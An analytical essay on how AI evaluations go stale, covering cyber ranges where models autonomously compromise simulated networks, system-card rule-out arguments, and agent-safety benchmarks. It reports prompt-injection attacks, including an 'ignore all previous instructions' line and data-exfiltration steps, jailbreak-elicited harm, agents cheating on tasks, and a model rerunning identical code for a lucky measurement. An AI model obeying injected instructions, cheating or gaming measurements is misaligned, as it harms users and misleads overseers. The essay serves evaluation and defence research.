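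Changing the scaffold can have as large an effect as changing the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark. Some of the difference may be luck, because the test counts only the best result, and the older Opus 4.5 reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold.

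An evaluation that ruled out a capability in a released model can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because users can write a better scaffold, spend more on each run or make more attempts than the testers did before release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score across a range of budgets instead of at one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not found the model's limit.

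### Cybench, from 2024 to a perfect score

In a capture-the-flag contest, hackers look for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable systems and prove their success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench, released in August 2024, consists of 40 challenges from four such contests. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of hacking skill, and Anthropic used it to assess its models' cyber capabilities broadly.

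In April 2026, about 20 months after Cybench's release, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges it attempted, in all ten trials of each. Anthropic did not run the other five challenges because its infrastructure could not support them. The company concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

Part of the apparent climb to 100% came from corrected grading. While preparing the card, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some successful answers as failures, and it warned that the corrected scores for older models might not match those it had published before. Differences between the Cybench scores in successive system cards can therefore reflect both better models and changes to the grading.

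By July 2026, Anthropic no longer listed Cybench among its cyber tests. Its card for Claude Opus 5 reports five others, two of them new to the company's cards.

Some practitioners had given up on such tests earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that his team considered the benchmarks "useless" by late 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater sells AI attack testing and gave no scores, so the claim is hard to weigh. Still, a team working full time on its own scaffold could plausibly exhaust a test months before a model developer using a generic scaffold.

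### The Last Ones

Contest challenges test one skill at a time. A real attack on a company has to link dozens of steps across many machines. Testers use simulated computer networks called cyber ranges to see whether an agent can do that. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

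The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step cyber task, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

As a rough estimate, the formula for independent steps gives a success rate of about 95.3% per step for an average of 16 steps out of 32, and about 97.6% for an average of 22. A difference of a little over two percentage points per step may therefore separate a model that never finished from one that sometimes did. But the same formula predicts that Opus 4.6 should have finished in 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 46%, and both did so less often. With ten runs each, this could be chance, or the hardest steps may have come late in the chain.

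OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the range too, in 2 of 10 runs, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in early May. The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. The institute warned that this failure did not show the model was unable to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly faced the industrial part. Within about two months, the newer version completed the simulation.

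How long The Last Ones stayed useful depended on the claim it was used to support. Until three successes in April 2026, its results supported the claim that no tested model could carry out a whole attack on a small, weakly defended network by itself. The range could still be used to compare models after that, because the best average was only 22 steps. A success is limited evidence of real-world attack ability, however, because the agent starts inside the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The institute expected that ranges without defences would soon be unable to distinguish between the strongest models, and planned harder ones.

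### How nearly full tests hid a gap

In the spring of 2026, people argued publicly about whether Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that the two scored similarly on many tests and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. On The Last Ones, one model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 2 of 10, which is no evidence of a difference. Both averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder.

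Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score per model. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

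Epoch AI gives two reasons why people had missed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so a better model could not score much higher. The gap was large on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests that still had plenty of room for higher scores. In both, models must turn known software flaws into working attacks.

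It takes some work to find the highest score a model could achieve on a test. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws permit the kind of attack that the test demands, so Epoch AI put the ceiling at 65%. A score of 60% would therefore look mediocre but be close to the limit. On CyberGym, a test with 1,507 older flaws, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to work from and suspected that the true ceiling was below 95%.

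The seven-month estimate depends on which benchmarks are in the index. Much of the improvement comes from big jumps on four of them, and the intervals for the two models overlap. Still, a gap in the same direction on several separate tests is stronger evidence than a tie on tests that could not have shown a gap.

Attackers need to find flaws as well as exploit them, but no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to distinguish the best models, so Epoch AI relied on real-world records. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so much of the increase could have come from people searching more. Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, one minor flaw and four false alarms,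 and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its lead over earlier models was unclear.

The new tests soon left little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra less than six months after Epoch AI had used the test to tell Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 apart.

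### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing its next major range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute left no weak route for agents to find, and it followed many standard defensive practices. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

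Two models solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time the AI Security Institute used it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had already raised its forecasts of cyber capability several times that year.

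The range could not rank the two Astra models by success rate, because both succeeded in every run. At 95% confidence, 11 successes out of 11 imply a success rate of at least 76%, and 12 out of 12 imply at least 78%, so the results don't show which model succeeds more often. The models still differed in time and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures also matter for safety, because attackers can make many attempts when each one is cheap.

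Somewhat higher reliability at each step could explain a jump from no successes to all successes on a long task, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports modest differences on individual skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. An agent that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would complete a 30-step attack only 16% of the time.

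The AI Security Institute also observed that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That sounds more like a model getting past one hard step that had stopped its predecessors, though the published success rates fit either explanation.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not describe what a member of the public can do with the released product. Switching them off is the right choice for measuring capability, since a refusal would hide it.

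Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching. A run that would have alerted a human defender could continue, so the test cannot show whether the models would stay hidden on a live network. Irregular's figures put GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, so the newer model had barely improved at this skill, which Zero Energy did not test. The simulated network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agent had fewer ways in and fewer systems to get through.

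The third caveat is that a wrong setting gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The agents had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. The result therefore supports the claim that these models can take over a fairly well secured network from within, but gives little support to the claim that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

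GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it was much weaker than the Astra models under the same conditions. They don't establish that it can't complete the tasks, since the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The results also bear on OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI gives its highest rating, Critical, to models that meet either of two conditions. One is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute said that the Zero Energy results supported the rating. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was not fully hardened, which is arguably the case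 because nobody was watching the network. Whether a model meets OpenAI's condition then depends partly on how secure a target must be to count as well-defended.

### What replaced the expired rule-outs

OpenAI soon had evidence that a capability was present after it could no longer rule it out. Anthropic also became unable to rule out a capability, in another field, but still believed it was absent and needed new grounds for that conclusion.

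Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for speeding up AI research at roughly the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks to rule out this capability, on the reasoning that a model unable to do them could not transform research either. The tasks included making code faster, forecasting a series of numbers and training a simulated four-legged robot.

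In the April card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, had passed the human-level thresholds, and that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that capabilities fall short. The model still scored 77.2% on one task, writing a compiler, short of the 90% mark, but Anthropic did not base its argument on that result. It stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score, because recent models all did about equally well on them, and kept those with open-ended scores to compare successive models.

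Anthropic's first substitute was to measure whether progress had sped up. It made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted one straight line to its models' scores from an earlier period and another to their scores from a later period. If the later line was no steeper, progress had not sped up, so AI could not have been speeding it up. This test was also meant to rule something out, and it failed to do so on first use because the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the earlier period ended. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain.

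Anthropic then argued that AI was not the cause. It interviewed the researchers behind the main advances, who said AI had not helped them significantly. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, since research also needs computing power. Several early stories of the model making a major discovery by itself turned out to be overstated when people looked into them.

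The rest of the evidence came from people who worked with the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The card also lists failures from daily use. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, including reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic cites this daily use as its main reason for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement.

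This evidence has several weaknesses. The survey covered only eighteen people, all employees of the company whose model they were judging, and outsiders cannot repeat it. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the staff this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the survey numbers, as it had for the previous model. Follow-up that is expected to move answers in the convenient direction is also a source of bias. A list of failures shows that a model is unreliable, but an unreliable model could still speed up research if people can check its work with little effort. Anthropic acknowledged some of these problems, writing that the basis for its judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others and that it held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

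Comparison with earlier models can support the judgement, since staff had used a series of them in the same work. A model that could replace staff would presumably feel very different from its predecessor. External testers found a more limited improvement. Given an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview still failed to complete the task, partly because it was poor at judging its own ideas.

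In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relies more on comparison with earlier models. It argues that the new model is about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, and no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, both of which it had already assessed. If an earlier model was below a threshold and the new one is no more capable, the new one is below it too. This argument requires only a test that can compare two models, which is much easier to find than one that can rule out a capability. Such tests existed for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

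The argument has three weaknesses. First, any mistake about the earlier model carries over to every model the company compares with it. Second, the argument can't be used for a model that is more capable than its predecessors, as Mythos Preview was. Third, test results may not be enough to show which model is stronger. On Anthropic's automated tests for biological and chemical weapons risk, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, so the company relied on additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger.

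A developer may also be able to rule out a capability in one system card but not in the next. In July, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own. By September, Anthropic could only call its influence-campaign result for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 inconclusive.

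## Why tests of harmful behaviour age differently from tests of capability

On a hacking test, better agents get higher scores until they succeed at everything, and then the test can no longer measure improvement. Scores on a test of harmful behaviour can rise or fall as agents improve, because the test only counts harm that an agent is both willing and able to do. The score can therefore rise even as developers make their models more careful. It can also fall almost to zero while attackers still get what they want.

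### Attempting and completing

Let a be the share of harmful tasks that a model attempts, and c the share of those attempts that it completes. The harm score is then

H = a × c

A model that attempts 40% of the harmful tasks in a test and completes 20% of its attempts scores 8%. Suppose its successor refuses more often and attempts only 30%, but completes 80% of its attempts, so it scores 24%. Safety training reduced the attempts, but the harm tripled because the new model is four times as likely to complete a task it attempts. To keep the score at 8%, the developer would have had to cut attempts to 10%.

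A weak model's low score on a test of harmful behaviour is little guide to how a more skilled version would behave. A model could score 8% because it attempts only 8% of the tasks and completes them all, or because it attempts every task and fails at 92% of them. With enough skill, the second model would score 100%. A better scaffold can also raise the score without a new model.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that records both factors when users openly ask an agent for something malicious. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variants with fewer details or an added hint bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. To order a forged passport, for example, the agent has to search hidden websites, open the right page and email the seller. The grader is mostly ordinary code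 that checks whether the agent called the necessary tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. Agents get partial credit, and a separate judge checks everything the agent wrote for refusals.

Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. An agent has little reason to refuse the harmless task, so its score on that task shows how well it uses the tools.

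In the first results, one model refused more tasks than another but did more harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Under it, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 3.5% of the tasks and had a harm score of 56.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7% and had a harm score of 68.7%. Dividing each harm score by the share of tasks not refused gives a completion rate of about 58% for Gemini and 82% for Claude. The comparison is rough, because a software fault removed about 16% of the tasks from the Gemini runs and because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses. For GPT-4o, the calculation matches the paper almost exactly. The model went ahead with 86.4% of the tasks and averaged 84.2% on them, and multiplying these gives the paper's harm score of 72.7%.

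### What a test has to record

To tell an unwilling agent from an unable one, testers need to know whether the agent refused, how far it got if it didn't, whether the run ended properly, and how it scored on harmless versions of the same tasks. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, reports separate rates for unsafe completions, correct refusals, completed harmless tasks, refused harmless tasks, and runs with no clear outcome.

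*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, reports an "attempted rate" alongside the rate of completed harm. It counts a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. Under this rule, a model that refuses half the time, independently in each run, would have an attempted rate of 87.5%. The rate is useful for finding models that never refuse, but it overstates *a* in the formula above.

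Unfinished runs can make even the newest models look safer than they are. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its on-screen interface. GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low reasoning effort and 0.2% at high effort. But at high effort, 94.7% of runs reached the step limit, nearly always because the agent was looping through the same few pages. Among the runs that finished, about 5% were harmful at low effort and about 4% at high effort. The 4% comes from a single harmful run out of roughly two dozen, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Some of the loops may also have been a clumsy form of caution, since they typically began after the agent had read the relevant fact about the person concerned. *SEAM* does not treat the near-zero rate as evidence of extra safety.

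### Three more benchmarks

In AgentHarm the user is malicious, but *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents with innocent users resist prompt injections in the text their tools return. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Each case begins after the agent has fetched the poisoned text, and a program checks whether the agent then calls the attacker's tool. Data theft counts as successful only if the agent both collects the private data and sends it off. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker added a line telling the agent to ignore all its previous instructions.

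Data theft has two steps, so its scores can be split much like the harm score. GPT-4 collected the data in 32.7% of valid cases and then sent it 97.7% of the time, for a total of 31.9%. Claude 2 collected it in 26.5% and sent it only 58.1% of the time, for a total of 14.8%. If Claude 2 had sent the data as reliably as GPT-4, its total would have been about 26%. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from not sending data it had already collected, and the scores don't show whether it refused to send the data or tried and failed.

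*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated office, messaging service, travel agency and bank. It combines 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. After each run, code checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent achieved the user's task and the attacker's goal, so an injected instruction cannot fool the grader as it might fool a language model. In the first tests, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found unsurprising because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had worked.

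*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of harm, from leaked data to physical injury, in 2,000 cases and 349 simulated environments. Most cases contain no explicit jailbreak, and the agent has to notice a danger and act sensibly. A small language model, trained on 4,000 human-labelled runs, reads the record of each run and labels it safe or unsafe. It was right on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o. The 16 agents in the first round behaved safely in between 18.8% and 59.8% of cases.

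Incompetence makes an agent look less safe on Agent-SafetyBench, because the benchmark covers dangerous mistakes such as giving a tool the wrong settings or failing to use a needed tool, for example to raise the alarm during a fire. Stronger agents generally scored as safer, the reverse of the pattern on AgentDojo. If a model became more skilled but no more or less willing to do harm, its results would tend to look more dangerous on AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and safer on Agent-SafetyBench.

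### Which of the four still separate models

Two studies provide newer scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran AgentHarm and InjecAgent on models from 2024 and 2025. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, ran AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench on newer models from Chinese developers. The table shows the results for those newer models without added defences. Both studies used only part of each benchmark, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the first ones. Lower is better in every row.

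| Benchmark and measure | First scores (2024) | Newer scores | Still separates models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score without a jailbreak | 13.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.2% for Mistral Large 2 | 11% to 76% across 18 models | Yes, among models up to 2025 |
| InjecAgent, attack success rate | 24% for GPT-4 | 1% to 83% across 22 models | Yes, but many good scores are close together |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | Under 25% for the best agents | 0% for GLM-5.2, 20.0% for MiMo V2.5-Pro, 62.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes |
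| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe runs | 40.2% to 81.2% | 21.7% for Kimi-K2.6, 23.8% for GLM-5.2, 28.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 | Not clearly, among these three |

On InjecAgent, ten of the 22 models had attack success rates below 14%. The benchmark still identifies weak models, but it ranks the better ones only roughly. The newer scores for InjecAgent and AgentHarm include no models from 2026, so they cannot show whether the two tests still distinguish between current frontier models.

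AgentDojo clearly separates the three newer models, although GLM-5.2's score is already at the floor and could not show further improvement. GLM-5.2 also completed the most user tasks when there was no attack (79.3%), while DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model most often attacked successfully, completed the fewest (58.6%). This reverses the 2024 pattern. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the change is what we would expect if growing skill first raises attack success and safety training later lowers it.

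Scores on Agent-SafetyBench have plenty of room to improve, but the benchmark still cannot rank the three models with confidence. With only 240 tasks per model, the 6.6-point gap between the best and worst could easily be due to chance. The original grader also limits how good a score can get. If it wrongly labels 8.5% of safe runs as unsafe, a perfectly safe agent will appear to misbehave in 8.5% of its runs.

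### One model, three rankings

Wang and colleagues examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one of these benchmarks in place of another. They tested up to 22 models with the benchmarks' official code. Besides AgentHarm and InjecAgent, they used R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. They also used AgentDojo, but tested only five models on it.

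For AgentHarm, the audit defines safety as one minus the average harm score and leaves out the benchmark's separate refusal flag. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails completely therefore gets the same safety score as an agent that refuses.

Of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 11%. But it was the second worst on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. Only 39% of its InjecAgent outputs were valid, and among those it resisted 32% of attacks. That rate rises to 74% if invalid outputs count as safe and falls to 12% if they count as successful attacks. OpenAI's o3-mini produced no invalid outputs, so its rate is 87% under all three rules. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already noticed that Llama-3.1 models often struggled to write valid tool calls and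 that the larger ones refused a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's low harm score on AgentHarm could come from failed tool calls or from refusals.

Other models' ranks also differed between benchmarks. GPT-4.1-nano was the best of the 18 on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Across the 19 models tested on both, the rank correlation was −0.33. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the differences, because each benchmark's ranking stayed nearly the same when Wang and colleagues resampled its items. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a developer who relies on a single score will choose a different model depending on which benchmark it comes from.

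The audit also shows how easily correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. Across 18 models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of +0.02. Among the first seven it was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at avoiding harm themselves. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is also uncertain, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models are left out at a time.

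With 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, and it ran each model only once on each benchmark. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, including Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the smallest in the study. If models drop out because they cannot handle the tools, the study loses the cases in which incompetence is most likely to be mistaken for safety.

AgentHarm has probably become a better measure of willingness as models have improved. Its tasks are easy, and GPT-4o already scored 89.9% on the harmless versions in 2024. Today's best models can presumably finish nearly every task they attempt, so c is close to 1 and the harm score is close to the attempt rate. If so, the risk of confusing willingness with capability now lies in longer and harder tests such as SEAM. Checking this would take refusal rates and harm scores from 2026 models, which the audit does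 not have.

### Safety scores and general capability

Researchers have long worried that safety scores might simply follow general ability. Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from progress in capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in skill as a gain in safety.

Later evidence is more mixed. Wang and colleagues combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge, into one measure of capability. This measure correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, but only −0.16 across 40 models. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41. The audit lists GPQA and AgentHarm safety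 scores for its 18 models, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of only about +0.12.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. On R-Judge, models' MMLU scores correlated at +0.71 with a measure that weights safe and unsafe records equally, but at only +0.16 with the share of safe records a model labelled correctly. R-Judge's own headline score has a different weakness, since a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

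These results are evidence against the idea that safety benchmarks in general simply measure capability. They are weaker evidence about the completion rate c, because knowing the answers to exam questions is different from working through a long task with tools. AgentHarm seems to measure willingness to a considerable degree. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97) between its safety scores and resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test without tools. The interval is wide, and some agreement was to be expected because both tests score compliance with harmful requests.

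### Training against known attacks

Weak models look safe because they are incompetent, but strong models can look safe because their developers have trained them on the attacks in the test or on similar ones. The attack success rate then falls towards zero, even though new attacks still work. Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this in 2024, writing that it is extremely easy to build a fragile defence that stops any specific attack. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding new attacks.

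In InjecAgent's first results, adding a line that told the agent to ignore its instructions nearly doubled the attack success rate against GPT-4 but cut it from 11.4% to 3.4% against Claude 2. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned to associate a well-known phrase with attacks will resist attacks that contain it better than attacks that don't.

Li and colleagues observed a similar effect in defences outside the model. They used an automated search to write protective rules and code around an agent, and a reviewing program rejected rules that depended on accidental details of the test, such as file names. Without the reviewer, the defences did as well or better on the tasks used in the search but scored an average of 19.5 points lower on tasks held back from it. They also contained more than twice as many rules tied to literal names in the benchmark.

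*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to resist attacks from a second model. The attacker stayed the same in the first method and kept learning from its failures in the second. The last row gives the success rate of the strongest attacker from the second method, which wrote new attacks for this test.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
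|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4% | 30.0% | 6.5% |
| Newly written attacks, success rate | 92.6% | Not reported | 49.8% |

The two trained models have similar AgentDojo scores, although one has more than four times the other's harm score on AgentHarm. Only 6.2% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the better model, but half of the new attacks did. Novelty explains only part of this gap, because the learning attacker wrote whole tasks, including the user's request and the tool descriptions, whereas AgentDojo only tests instructions planted in the data that tools return. The model is also far smaller than frontier models, but the stronger attacks carried over to models that weren't involved in the training. Against GPT-5, the attacker's success rate rose from 12.3% before the contest to 22.5% after it.

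### What a near-zero score supports

If an agent resists all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks, and future attacks are drawn at random from the same source, their true success rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But real attackers try variations and keep whatever works, so a bound calculated from a fixed list may be a poor guide to the success rate they achieve.

The route of an attack can matter as much as its wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models and placed the same malicious text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the data and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two routes. For most models, though, the usual test,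 which uses the data route, was not badly wrong. The median model's worse route was only 1.4 percentage points worse than the data route. A near-zero score on the usual test is therefore often a fair guide to the other route, but testers cannot know which models are exceptions until they try both.

Testers also have to check that the agent can still do its job. When Li and colleagues tested a defence called CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded, but the defended agents also completed none of their users' tasks. GLM-5.2's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is better evidence of resistance, because the model completed 79.3% of user tasks and so was clearly able to act.

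With that check in place, a near-zero score is enough to prefer an agent to a competitor that fails the same attacks by the same route. If two agents both score near zero, the scores cannot show which is safer, and they are only weak evidence that either is safe to connect to accounts that attackers have a strong reason to target.

Human attackers who can adapt provide a harder test. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the contest easily separated strong models from weak ones. Even at the 0.3% rate, a persistent attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in about 230 attempts, if attempts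 were independent. However, contest results are harder to compare over time than scores on a fixed test, because the participants and their methods change.

### Cheating as a test that still discriminates

The tracker, which Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, also includes a propensity test with no attacker. Agents get ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which they cheat to complete them. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and their scores still vary widely. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

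One likely reason for the wide spread is that Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly. Another is that the usual training to refuse harmful requests does not help much, because the requests in this test are harmless and the agent has to fulfil them honestly.

The cheating rate is also the product of how often an agent gets stuck and how often it cheats when stuck, since an agent has less reason to cheat when it can do the task honestly. An agent that gets stuck in 2% of runs and cheats in 40% of those would have a cheating rate of 0.8%. If harder tasks left it stuck in half of its runs and it still cheated in 40% of those, the rate would be 20%. Gray Swan's headline figure does not separate the two factors, so a low rate might not last on harder tasks. The rate could also be low because a model recognised that it was being tested.

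The test is less useful for comparing models that rarely cheat. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Testers would need about 16,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small at the usual 95% confidence level.

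## New action spaces and interfaces

A test of harmful behaviour covers the actions agents could take when its designers wrote it. If agents later gain new ways to act, the score may stay correct for the old actions while those become a smaller share of what agents do. The test can then become outdated without any sign of this in its results.

### Falling coverage

Let q be the share of an agent's use that consists of kinds of action the test covers. Let hₜ be the rate of harm in those tested kinds and hᵤ the rate in the untested kinds. The real rate of harm is then

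H = q × hₜ + (1 − q) × hᵤ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent does harm in 1% of actions of the kinds tested and 6% of all other actions. If the tested kinds make up 90% of use, the overall rate of harm is 1.5%. If their share falls to 30%, the overall rate rises to 4.5%. Rerunning the test won't reveal this increase, because the agent's behavior in the test hasn't changed and the result will still be 1%.

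The test understates harm by (1 − q) × (hᵤ − hₜ). A developer can often estimate the first factor from records of what its agents do. Estimating the second requires trials of the new kinds of action, although a rough upper limit doesn't take many. With coverage at 30%, the real rate stays below 2% as long as hᵤ is below about 2.4%. If 122 trials resemble real use and none ends in harm, the developer can be 95% confident that hᵤ is below that level.

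The formula assumes that adding new kinds of action leaves the old ones as safe as they were, which may be wrong. An email agent that gains a browser can read an instruction planted on a web page and follow it by sending an email. The test covers sending email but doesn't give the agent a browser, so the score doesn't include this risk.

### From function calls to teams of agents

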